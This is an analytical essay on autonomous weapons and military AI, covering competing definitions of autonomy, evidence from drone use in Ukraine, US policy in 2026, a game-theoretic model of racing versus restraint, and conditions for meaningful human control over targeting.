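# Reasons for caution in the race to increase autonomy in warfare

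## Autonomy, human control and two kinds of reason for restraint

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Warships have for decades carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot, and some definitions also include landmines. Armed forces have mostly confined autonomous weapons to targets like missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that states are now loosening those limits while adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets.

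Governments have debated for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons call for new international rules, and they remain divided, the Turkish outlet Anews reported in November 2026. People who urge restraint do so for different reasons. Some think the weapons endanger the states that deploy them, through accidents or through wars that grow out of control. Others think the weapons wrong the people they are used against. A person can hold either view without the other, but both depend on what counts as autonomy. International forums have no agreed definition of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress.

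### Two definitions

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Under the 2023 edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording in 2012 was "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is the same. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

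The definition therefore depends on what it means to "select" a target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has already selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous when an officer sends it at the six tanks on a certain road, even if the missile determines which of the six to hit. The same missile is autonomous if the officer sends it to look for any tank of that model in the next valley.

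The ICRC uses nearly the same words (weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention) but explains them by describing how the weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. "Select" refers only to this match. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. In the first edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC resists describing machines as making decisions, arguing that a person always decides to launch the attack.

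The two definitions classify some weapons differently. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous because the victim sets off the charge and nobody chose the victim. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber weapons. It also classes homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. A missile's category therefore depends partly on how a crew fires it. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that only lock on to pre-defined targets, but it includes some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and munitions that fire when their own sensors detect a vehicle. The definitions differ partly because the Pentagon needs to know which projects require senior approval, while the ICRC wants to define what a treaty should cover.

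Engineers often reserve the word "autonomous" for machines more capable than a mine, which can interpret a complicated scene and choose among several courses of action. They call a device "automatic" if it applies a fixed rule to a simple input, as a tripwire does. The line between the two is blurry, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, along a "spectrum of automation". Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC includes sophistication in its definition, which seems right, because even a crude machine can strike something that no person picked. Sophistication does affect what the user can foresee, though. A mine goes off when something presses it, but a system that keeps learning after activation may fire in circumstances its user never imagined. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict or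 explain.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attacks or can stop them. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, which expressly includes systems that an operator can override.

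American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often speak as if it did. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy's 2023 revision, treats the requirement as a myth (Horowitz 2025, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before that revision by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgment hours before the weapon fires.

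Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them, which would put the human on the loop. None of these labels establishes whether the person has meaningful human control. That requires enough involvement to understand, direct and answer for a use of force, though the exact conditions are disputed.

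### Munition, platform, operation

Autonomy can also enter a military at different heights. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, distinguishes three.

Horowitz's example at the level of the munition is Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and destroys a certain type of radar. A person still launches it at a chosen time and place, and must make sure a lawful target is there, because the Harpy will hit a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a base. At the level of the platform, a ship or aircraft would choose targets and fire its own weapons at them. Horowitz knew of almost no such platforms in service apart from defensive guns. At the level of the operational system, software would replace commanders and their staff. It would estimate the chance of winning, decide whether to attack, draw up the plan and direct the human or robotic units that carry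 it out.

He thinks the ethical problems grow at higher levels. An autonomous munition raises few questions that a homing missile does not already raise, whereas an operational system could leave people feeling that nobody was responsible for the casualties. In 2016 no such system appeared to exist, even in research. That has partly changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, describes Delta, Ukrainian software that merges reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and helps units manage around 400 types of drone. These tasks make up much of a military staff's work. In a typical strike mission on either side of the war in Ukraine, however, a commander still decides whether to attack, and CSIS describes software that would run the whole sequence from detection to attack as a future development.

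### Four cases

| Case | Source of the target choice | Human role | Autonomous weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | The gun's sensors and computer | On the loop | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | In the loop | No |
| Drone that completes its attack after an enemy jams its radio link | The pilot or the drone, depending on the software | In the loop until the link fails, then out of it | Sometimes |
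| Software that produces target lists for human approval | The software proposes, an officer approves | In the loop, at least formally | No, on the wording of both definitions |

Hardly anyone objects to the gun, although it is an autonomous weapon. Horowitz says an operator normally identifies incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. If too many arrive at once, the operator turns on the automatic mode but can still switch it off. Klare adds that such guns cannot go out and search for targets. The Pentagon exempts such supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships or installations against objects rather than people, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

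The remotely piloted drone worries many people more, but it is not autonomous, because its pilot still chooses the target and when to strike, even from another continent. Adding an autopilot does not change this, since both definitions concern the choice of target and the use of force, not navigation.

A jammed drone is harder to classify. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator and crash or drift off course when jamming or terrain cuts it, as CSIS notes, so designers have a reason to let the drone carry on alone. If the pilot has marked one particular tank and the link fails three seconds before impact, the drone homes in on a target that a person chose, and neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would call it an autonomous weapon. But if the tank drives behind some trees, the drone, still cut off, might find two tanks on the other side and attack the one that better fits its stored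 image. Designers could also set the drone to fire at its own discretion whenever it loses contact, a possibility that Klare mentions. In this last case the drone has clearly started to select targets in mid-flight, and the case with the trees falls somewhere between this case and the first.

These drones differ only in their software and in what the pilot did before the link failed, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the airframe. The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive addressed this problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed so that, after losing communications, they do not engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under the 2023 edition, a weapon with any mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously loses the exemption from senior review that semi-autonomous weapons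 have, even if nobody ever jams it. Even in the easier case, where the pilot marked the tank before the link failed, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it.

Even specialists use the term "autonomy" loosely. CSIS states in one paper that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

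Target-list software is an AI decision-support system that proposes targets for a person to approve or reject, and it does not fire weapons. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapon systems, and the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems. But the Pentagon also defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, which is what the software does. The approval step keeps a human in the loop. A person is selecting targets if the officer examines the evidence and regularly rejects proposals, but if the officer approves everything, the software is in effect selecting them, even though its code has not changed.

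CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend its definition of autonomous weapons to any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read strictly, that would still exclude software that needs a human's approval to engage. Elsewhere in the same argument, CSIS would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only sorts surveillance photographs. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions over redesigning them.

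### The rules for any attack

However the weapon is classified, its users must obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The rule of distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify targets and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

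Whether an attack is lawful depends on circumstances that can change. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A gunner who selects the vehicle at the moment of firing can check how it is being used, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time.

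### Four kinds of objection

Prudential reasons for restraint concern the state's own interests, chiefly its security, while moral reasons concern what the state owes to others, including enemy soldiers and civilians. Even a government with no concern for foreigners would have prudential reasons for restraint.

Objections can also be contingent, meaning they would disappear if the technology or its use improved enough, or in-principle, meaning they would remain even if the machine performed perfectly. The two distinctions are independent of each other.

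One argument for caution that is both prudential and contingent is that the machines are untested. Klare points out that much of the technology is new to combat, and that in one experiment an image classifier repeatedly misidentified a turtle as a rifle. If a state fields such software too early, it may fail in battle or hit the wrong target, though enough realistic testing would resolve this concern.

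Klare also worries about swarms of drones that hunt submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and no amount of testing would resolve this worry. A state relies on those submarines to hit back after a surprise attack. If it comes to believe that a swarm can find them, it may feel pressure to launch before it loses them. The argument for restraint is prudential, because that pressure endangers the state that sent the swarm. It is also in-principle, because the pressure arises without any malfunction and increases the better the swarm works. A state could avoid the problem by keeping its swarms away from these submarines, so the objection applies to this particular mission and not to other uses of autonomy.

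The moral objection that autonomous weapons might kill surrendering soldiers depends on what machines can do. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, and killing him would be a grave wrong. The ICRC fears that in sensor data his movements could resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and shoot. A machine that could reliably tell the difference would remove the objection. The ICRC holds that only humans can reliably judge such contexts. If that is true, the objection would be permanent in practice, though it would still rest on a claim about machines' abilities.

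The moral argument from dignity applies even to a weapon that never errs and kills only people whom the law permits soldiers to kill. Horowitz quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". On this view, killing people with such a weapon still wrongs them, because no one able to understand what a death means chose to kill them.

### Caution and prohibition

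Accepting one of these objections does not require supporting a ban. A state can instead delay a weapon, test it, restrict where and against what its forces use it, or require senior approval. American policy, for example, urges caution without prohibiting autonomous weapons. Unless an exemption applies, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, after tests under realistic conditions that account for enemy countermeasures. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

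Most advocates of new law want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The ICRC would prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation, and require effective human supervision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants both prohibitions and restrictions, according to Anews.

Whether an objection is contingent or in-principle is a poor guide to whether it supports a temporary limit or a ban. States banned anti-personnel mines, after first trying restrictions, because the mines struck soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. That objection is contingent, since a sufficiently discriminating mine is at least imaginable. Conversely, someone may be convinced that killing by machine is always wrong and still doubt that inspectors could detect cheating on a treaty, because they would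 learn little from the outside of a jammed drone.

Caution also has disadvantages, because a state that waits gives up whatever the weapon would have done for it in the meantime, including the soldiers it might have kept out of danger. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. How much a state loses by waiting depends a good deal on what its rivals are doing and on what each side believes about the others.

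## Why competition pushes states toward greater autonomy

Armed forces have four main reasons to want autonomy. A weapon that needs no instructions can react faster, and it can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. One operator can use many such weapons at once, and soldiers can stay further from the fighting. Not all of these advantages require a machine that chooses its own targets. The best-documented evidence from Ukraine concerns drones whose pilots still choose the targets.

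### Four military advantages

Sauer (2016) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* but acknowledges that militaries expect real benefits from them, including speed. A remotely piloted weapon always reacts late, because its video has to reach the pilot and the pilot's command has to travel back. A weapon that selects its own target avoids this delay, which Sauer counts as a tactical advantage. The delay hardly matters against a parked truck, but it matters a great deal against an incoming missile or an enemy weapon that also reacts without a pilot. The value of speed therefore depends partly on what the enemy has built.

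The radio link is also a weakness because an enemy can jam it, take it over, or use its signals to find the weapon. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, electronic warfare has been one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems in Ukraine. Russian forces jam satellite navigation as well as control links, so designers give drones cameras and software that can find a target again and keep steering toward it after the pilot loses contact.

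Autonomy also lets an army attack with more drones at a time than it has pilots. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* recounts that Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told the BBC in 2021 that pairing people with machines was one way to regain "quantitative mass". In August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called for Ukraine to increase the number of long-range drones it sends against targets in Russia from just over 300 a day to 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A month later he said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. Neither figure measures autonomy, since a drone that flies to coordinates fixed before launch doesn't select its own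 target, but a country launching 1,000 drones a day would struggle to find a pilot to watch each one.

Robots can also take over dangerous work. In October 2026 a ground robot from a Ukrainian National Guard unit in the Kharkiv sector drove 19 km by itself on a supply mission, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Earlier that year Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without Ukrainian casualties. Such robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In a comparable operation in December 2024, however, soldiers steered the ground robots by remote control.

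Distance protected those soldiers, and an army can get most of this benefit while a person still approves every shot. It cannot do the same with speed and resistance to jamming, because waiting for an operator slows the weapon down and reaching one requires a radio link that an enemy can jam. These two advantages therefore give states the strongest incentive to let weapons select targets.

### The evidence from Ukraine

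The best-documented gains come from terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch of an attack. A pilot steers a small first-person-view (FPV) drone using video from its camera and marks a target. The software then guides the drone to the target, even if the link to the pilot fails. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and reported that autonomous guidance raised FPV drones' hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, the drones no longer depend on a stable link or a highly skilled pilot, and frontline units often lack both. Units often need only one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. A company called The Fourth Law mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100.

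These figures are roughly consistent. At a hit rate of 10–20%, a unit needs an average of five to ten drones per hit, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than 1.5. The prices also suggest why a commander would find the module hard to refuse. If a unit needs eight drones per target without guidance and two with it, and each module costs $100, the modules add $200 per target but save six drones. They therefore save money if a drone costs more than about $33.

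But the hit rates come from people who use or sell the drones. Interviews cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software rather than, say, better crews or easier targets. Some of the findings also date from 2024, when AI-enhanced drones were still rare. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them that year, equal to around 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and its technology accelerator, Brave1, said that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold that year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. This is the government's own count, and if the starting number was small, AI-guided strikes may still be a minority of strikes. The ministry and Brave1 have also run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle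 from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Giving every drone the same task allows a fairer comparison than interviews do.

Some Ukrainian drones now seem to go beyond terminal guidance. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites analysts who say that crews launch the Hornet toward a designated area, where it identifies and tracks targets by itself. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones toward a rough area over 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". Jamming and distance make this autonomy appealing, since no pilot has to see the target before launch or keep a link to the drone all the way there.

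Brown's description leaves open whether a person approves each of the Hornet's strikes. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. CSIS had concluded from its older interviews that weapons able to find, select and attack targets independently did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. One specialist told UNN that operators would remain necessary in the short and medium term, because a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

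The evidence about Russia's drones is weaker. In 2024 Computer Weekly wrote that both armies were "reportedly" using drones capable of killing without oversight. CSIS's 2026 paper on autonomy contradicts itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems.

### Robert Work's question

Anyone planning against Russia therefore has to decide how much autonomy to assume its weapons will have. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described this problem in 2016, before most of these weapons existed. On 30 March he said that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision", according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He made an exception only for areas where events move faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he thought authoritarian governments might delegate more, because autonomous weapons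 would let a few leaders keep the power to act to themselves.

About five weeks later, Work raised the possibility that competitors would "go to Terminators" while American machines still only helped people. If the Terminators could decide faster, he asked, "even if they’re bad, how would we respond?" *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes the remark as a statement of the dilemma that states face. Work was imagining a rival whose machines had poor judgement, and he still thought their speed might force America to delegate decisions to machines too.

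Part of his evidence about the rival was a forecast. Inverse's *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia* describes a speech in which he quoted a Russian prediction that a fully robotic unit, able to conduct military operations independently, might be possible in the near future. The prediction could reflect a real programme or be a boast. Planners who wrongly dismiss it as a boast may lose a war, so they have reason to prepare either way.

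### Policy in 2026

Ten years later, the US government has made speed of adoption a priority. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered national security agencies to accelerate their use of AI and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He justified the order partly by saying that rivals had continued to deploy AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", though the memorandum names no rivals and gives no examples.

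Trump also required that military AI be reliable and controllable, that agencies test it rigorously, and that commanders remain accountable. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was blunter in an order quoted by Lawfare, writing that in military AI "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what people intend and what the AI does.

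The Pentagon is also reorganising, after revising its targeting doctrine in April to give AI a larger role. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. Officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

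The command has "Autonomous Warfare" in its name, but its approved mission is more about fielding large numbers of unmanned systems at low cost than about letting machines make decisions. Vincent quotes a plan to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The Pentagon could do much of this with drones whose pilots choose every target, but a foreign government that sees the command's name might not assume that pilots will make those choices.

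In 2023 a Russian diplomat told a UN forum that many delegations prioritized human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to Computer Weekly. The same article points to China's policy of civil-military fusion, which directs commercial technology toward military goals. Scharre mentions Chinese scholars who have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. This shows that Chinese strategists take autonomy seriously, but not how much authority Chinese commanders give to machines. An American commission on AI predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field systems that they had tested less rigorously than the United States would. That prediction may be right, and Scharre agrees that both countries care less about safety and law, but it comes from one of their competitors.

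### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even when neither side wants a war, or even an advantage. Each might be happy to stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped.

Scharre takes the idea of the security dilemma from Robert Jervis, along with a complication from another political scientist, Charles Glaser. A state may benefit from making its rival less secure, since a rival that feels weaker may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both states may end up with the same balance of power as before and less money, or with a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French research, and its use increased soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either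 a significant advantage.

Autonomy makes the security dilemma harder in one respect, because outsiders cannot tell from a drone's airframe how much authority its software has, and an update could change that overnight. Cautious planners will tend to assume it has a lot. Some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's defensive gun, are much less likely to provoke a response because they threaten few people who are not attacking.

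### A model with two states

A simple game shows when the dilemma traps states. Suppose two states each choose whether to race, by fielding autonomous weapons as fast as they can, or to show restraint. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth V, while a state that shows restraint as its rival races loses L. Each state that races also creates a risk of accidents and escalation, with an expected harm of C to both states. If both race, their advantages cancel out and each bears the risk from both programmes, a total loss of 2C. If neither races, both get 0.

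With V = 3 and L = 4, each state receives the following payoffs. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real costs.

| Outcome for the state | Payoff | C = 1 | C = 3.5 | C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both show restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | V − C | 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | −2C | −2 | −7 | −10 |
| It shows restraint alone | −L − C | −5 | −7.5 | −9 |

When C = 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 2 instead of 0 if the rival shows restraint, and −2 instead of −5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. Promises of restraint do not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state would gain by breaking its promise. The states would need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

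When C = 3.5, a state's best choice is to match its rival. If the rival shows restraint, racing yields −0.5 and restraint yields 0. If the rival races, racing yields −7 and restraint yields −7.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each state is willing to show restraint if it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint. In general, that probability must exceed (L − C)/(L − V), which is 10% at C = 3.9 and 90% at C = 3.1.

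When C = 5, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. A state that shows restraint alone does very badly, with a payoff of −9, but it would get −10 if it joined the race. It therefore has reason to show restraint even without a treaty or trust in its rival, as long as it judges the payoffs accurately.

The pattern arises because a state bears the cost of its rival's programme whether or not it races itself, so only the cost of its own programme, C, should affect its decision. It should compare C with V if the rival shows restraint and with L if the rival races. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment implies that C is smaller than L. Work's fear of bad but fast Terminators is a fear that L is large. Whether they are right depends on how likely and how severe accidents and escalation would be.

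### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both states know C, but no government does. Suppose both believe that C is 1 when it is really 5. Both will race and get −10, even though restraint would have been the best choice for each of them alone. A state that overestimates the danger, on the other hand, may leave itself open to attack needlessly. Scharre notes that engineers cannot know the accident rate of a weapon they are still developing, so governments decide whether to race when they know least about the danger.

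This account of competition also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Companies profit from selling the weapons, and armed services may gain budgets and commands, while other people suffer much of the harm from an accident, so a government might race even when racing is bad for the country. Domestic pressure can also favour restraint. The AI company Anthropic asked for assurances in its Pentagon contract that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said that troops must be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations.

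Adding a third state makes restraint harder. Two rivals that trust each other may still race because neither trusts the third, so each must expect the other to race. If all three race, each state also bears 3C.

V and L can also differ between states. For Ukraine, losing could mean the end of the country, so L may exceed any plausible C. Its choices are therefore poor evidence of what would be prudent for a state at peace. If V were larger than L, the assurance game would disappear, and for values of C between them each state would want to race only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken. Finally, the payoffs include only costs to the two states, so they leave out the death of a civilian in a third country unless it harms one of the two.

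### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre, a former US soldier who studies autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for the competition in military AI, though politicians and critics often use it. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and a state that modernises its forces, even to compete with a rival, is not automatically in an arms race.

Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%, as it did when Britain and Germany competed to build warships before the First World War. By comparison, Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research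 in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. He accepts that nations may be racing to adopt AI across their industries, but points out that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the related objection that private companies lead the development of AI, mostly for profit, and that the leading ones do not make weapons. It adds that national progress can be measured in so many ways that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead.

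Wallace's spending argument is weaker than it was in 2021, because a budget share from 2020 cannot show what is happening in 2026, and a small share could be growing fast. Still, nobody has shown that there is an arms race in autonomy by his test. World military spending rose by 6.8% in 2023, according to figures quoted by Computer Weekly. That is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race, and most of the money had nothing to do with autonomy. Russia's reported $12 billion for drones in 2027 gives no growth rate without a figure for the year before. Ukraine's AI-guided strikes rose tenfold, but that measures the use of weapons in a war, not spending.

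Whatever the competition is called, Scharre does not conclude that it is safe. He describes an "arms race in speed", borrowing the term from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other. If one side automates to react faster, the other has to automate to keep up, and people may lose control of the fighting without either side gaining an advantage. This can happen without higher spending, since changing the settings on existing weapons might be enough. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with automated trading, but regulators can halt the market, while no authority can halt fighting between states.

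He also worries that fear of falling behind will lead armed forces to skip safety tests. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Slow bureaucracy does not prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

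The Osprey case shows that deadlines can lead to deaths, but it is weaker evidence that competition between states can, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Scharre's claim that rivalry would have the same effect is a reasonable inference, since a rival can create a deadline as easily as a budget can. Hegseth's order comes closer to direct evidence, because it cites a race as the reason for accepting imperfect alignment.

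Scharre therefore advises governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, since the talk may encourage others to cut corners. In the model, this advice matters most when C = 3.5, because each state is then willing to show restraint if it thinks its rival probably will. An official who announces a race gives the rival a reason to doubt that the official's state will hold back. When C = 1, both states race whatever anyone says.

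## How human control over war can erode

Competition can weaken human control even where a person still has to approve every attack. An army that wants to move faster can keep the approval step but give the approver more targets, less time or less information. A human then remains in the loop, but it is unclear how much they control. Diplomats and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", but it is difficult to explain what makes control meaningful.

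### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

A system, meaning the machine and its operators, meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must do so reliably, not by luck. The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would register children if they were at the target, and would not register any if there were none. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it was relying on snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

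The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the software, nobody meets the condition.

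Tracking and tracing can both fail even when a human presses the button. Imagine that software shows an officer a blurry picture of a vehicle, labelled "rocket launcher, 94%". Engineers trained the software on photographs of launchers hidden in orchards, so it gives this label to almost any long vehicle parked among trees. This vehicle is a farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes. The officer sees nothing that contradicts the label and approves the strike. Tracking fails because the officer would have approved the strike whether the vehicle was a launcher or a lorry. Tracing fails because the officer believes the software is right 94% of the time in places like this, while the engineers, who know it is less reliable, assume that officers study the video before approving a strike.

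An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town may have full control of it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call the attack a deliberate crime.

### Too little time and too many targets

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later paper on the same idea, warns that people may be unable to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics raised a similar worry about American targeting, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

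Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers work around the clock. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target. That might be enough time to open a recent satellite image and check how old the intelligence is, but probably not to send a drone for another look. More realistically, if each reviewer works an eight-hour shift, the average falls to 4.8 minutes. If two people also have to review each target separately, it falls to 2.4 minutes.

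Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than others. With all 14,400 minutes available, they could give five minutes to each of the 900 targets that look easiest and still have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This works well if the difficult cases look difficult, but an out-of-date record labelled with high confidence looks easy and would get only five minutes.

A single operator facing 30 incoming drones in one minute has two seconds for each. Fourteen more operators would raise that to 30 seconds, if they could divide up the drones without confusion. Otherwise the operator's only real decision is whether to switch the defences to automatic for that minute, as a ship's crew does with a close-in gun. The operator gives up little by doing this if the sky contains only enemy drones. If an airliner might also be nearby, the operator has to consider that possibility before switching,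 because there will be no time afterwards.

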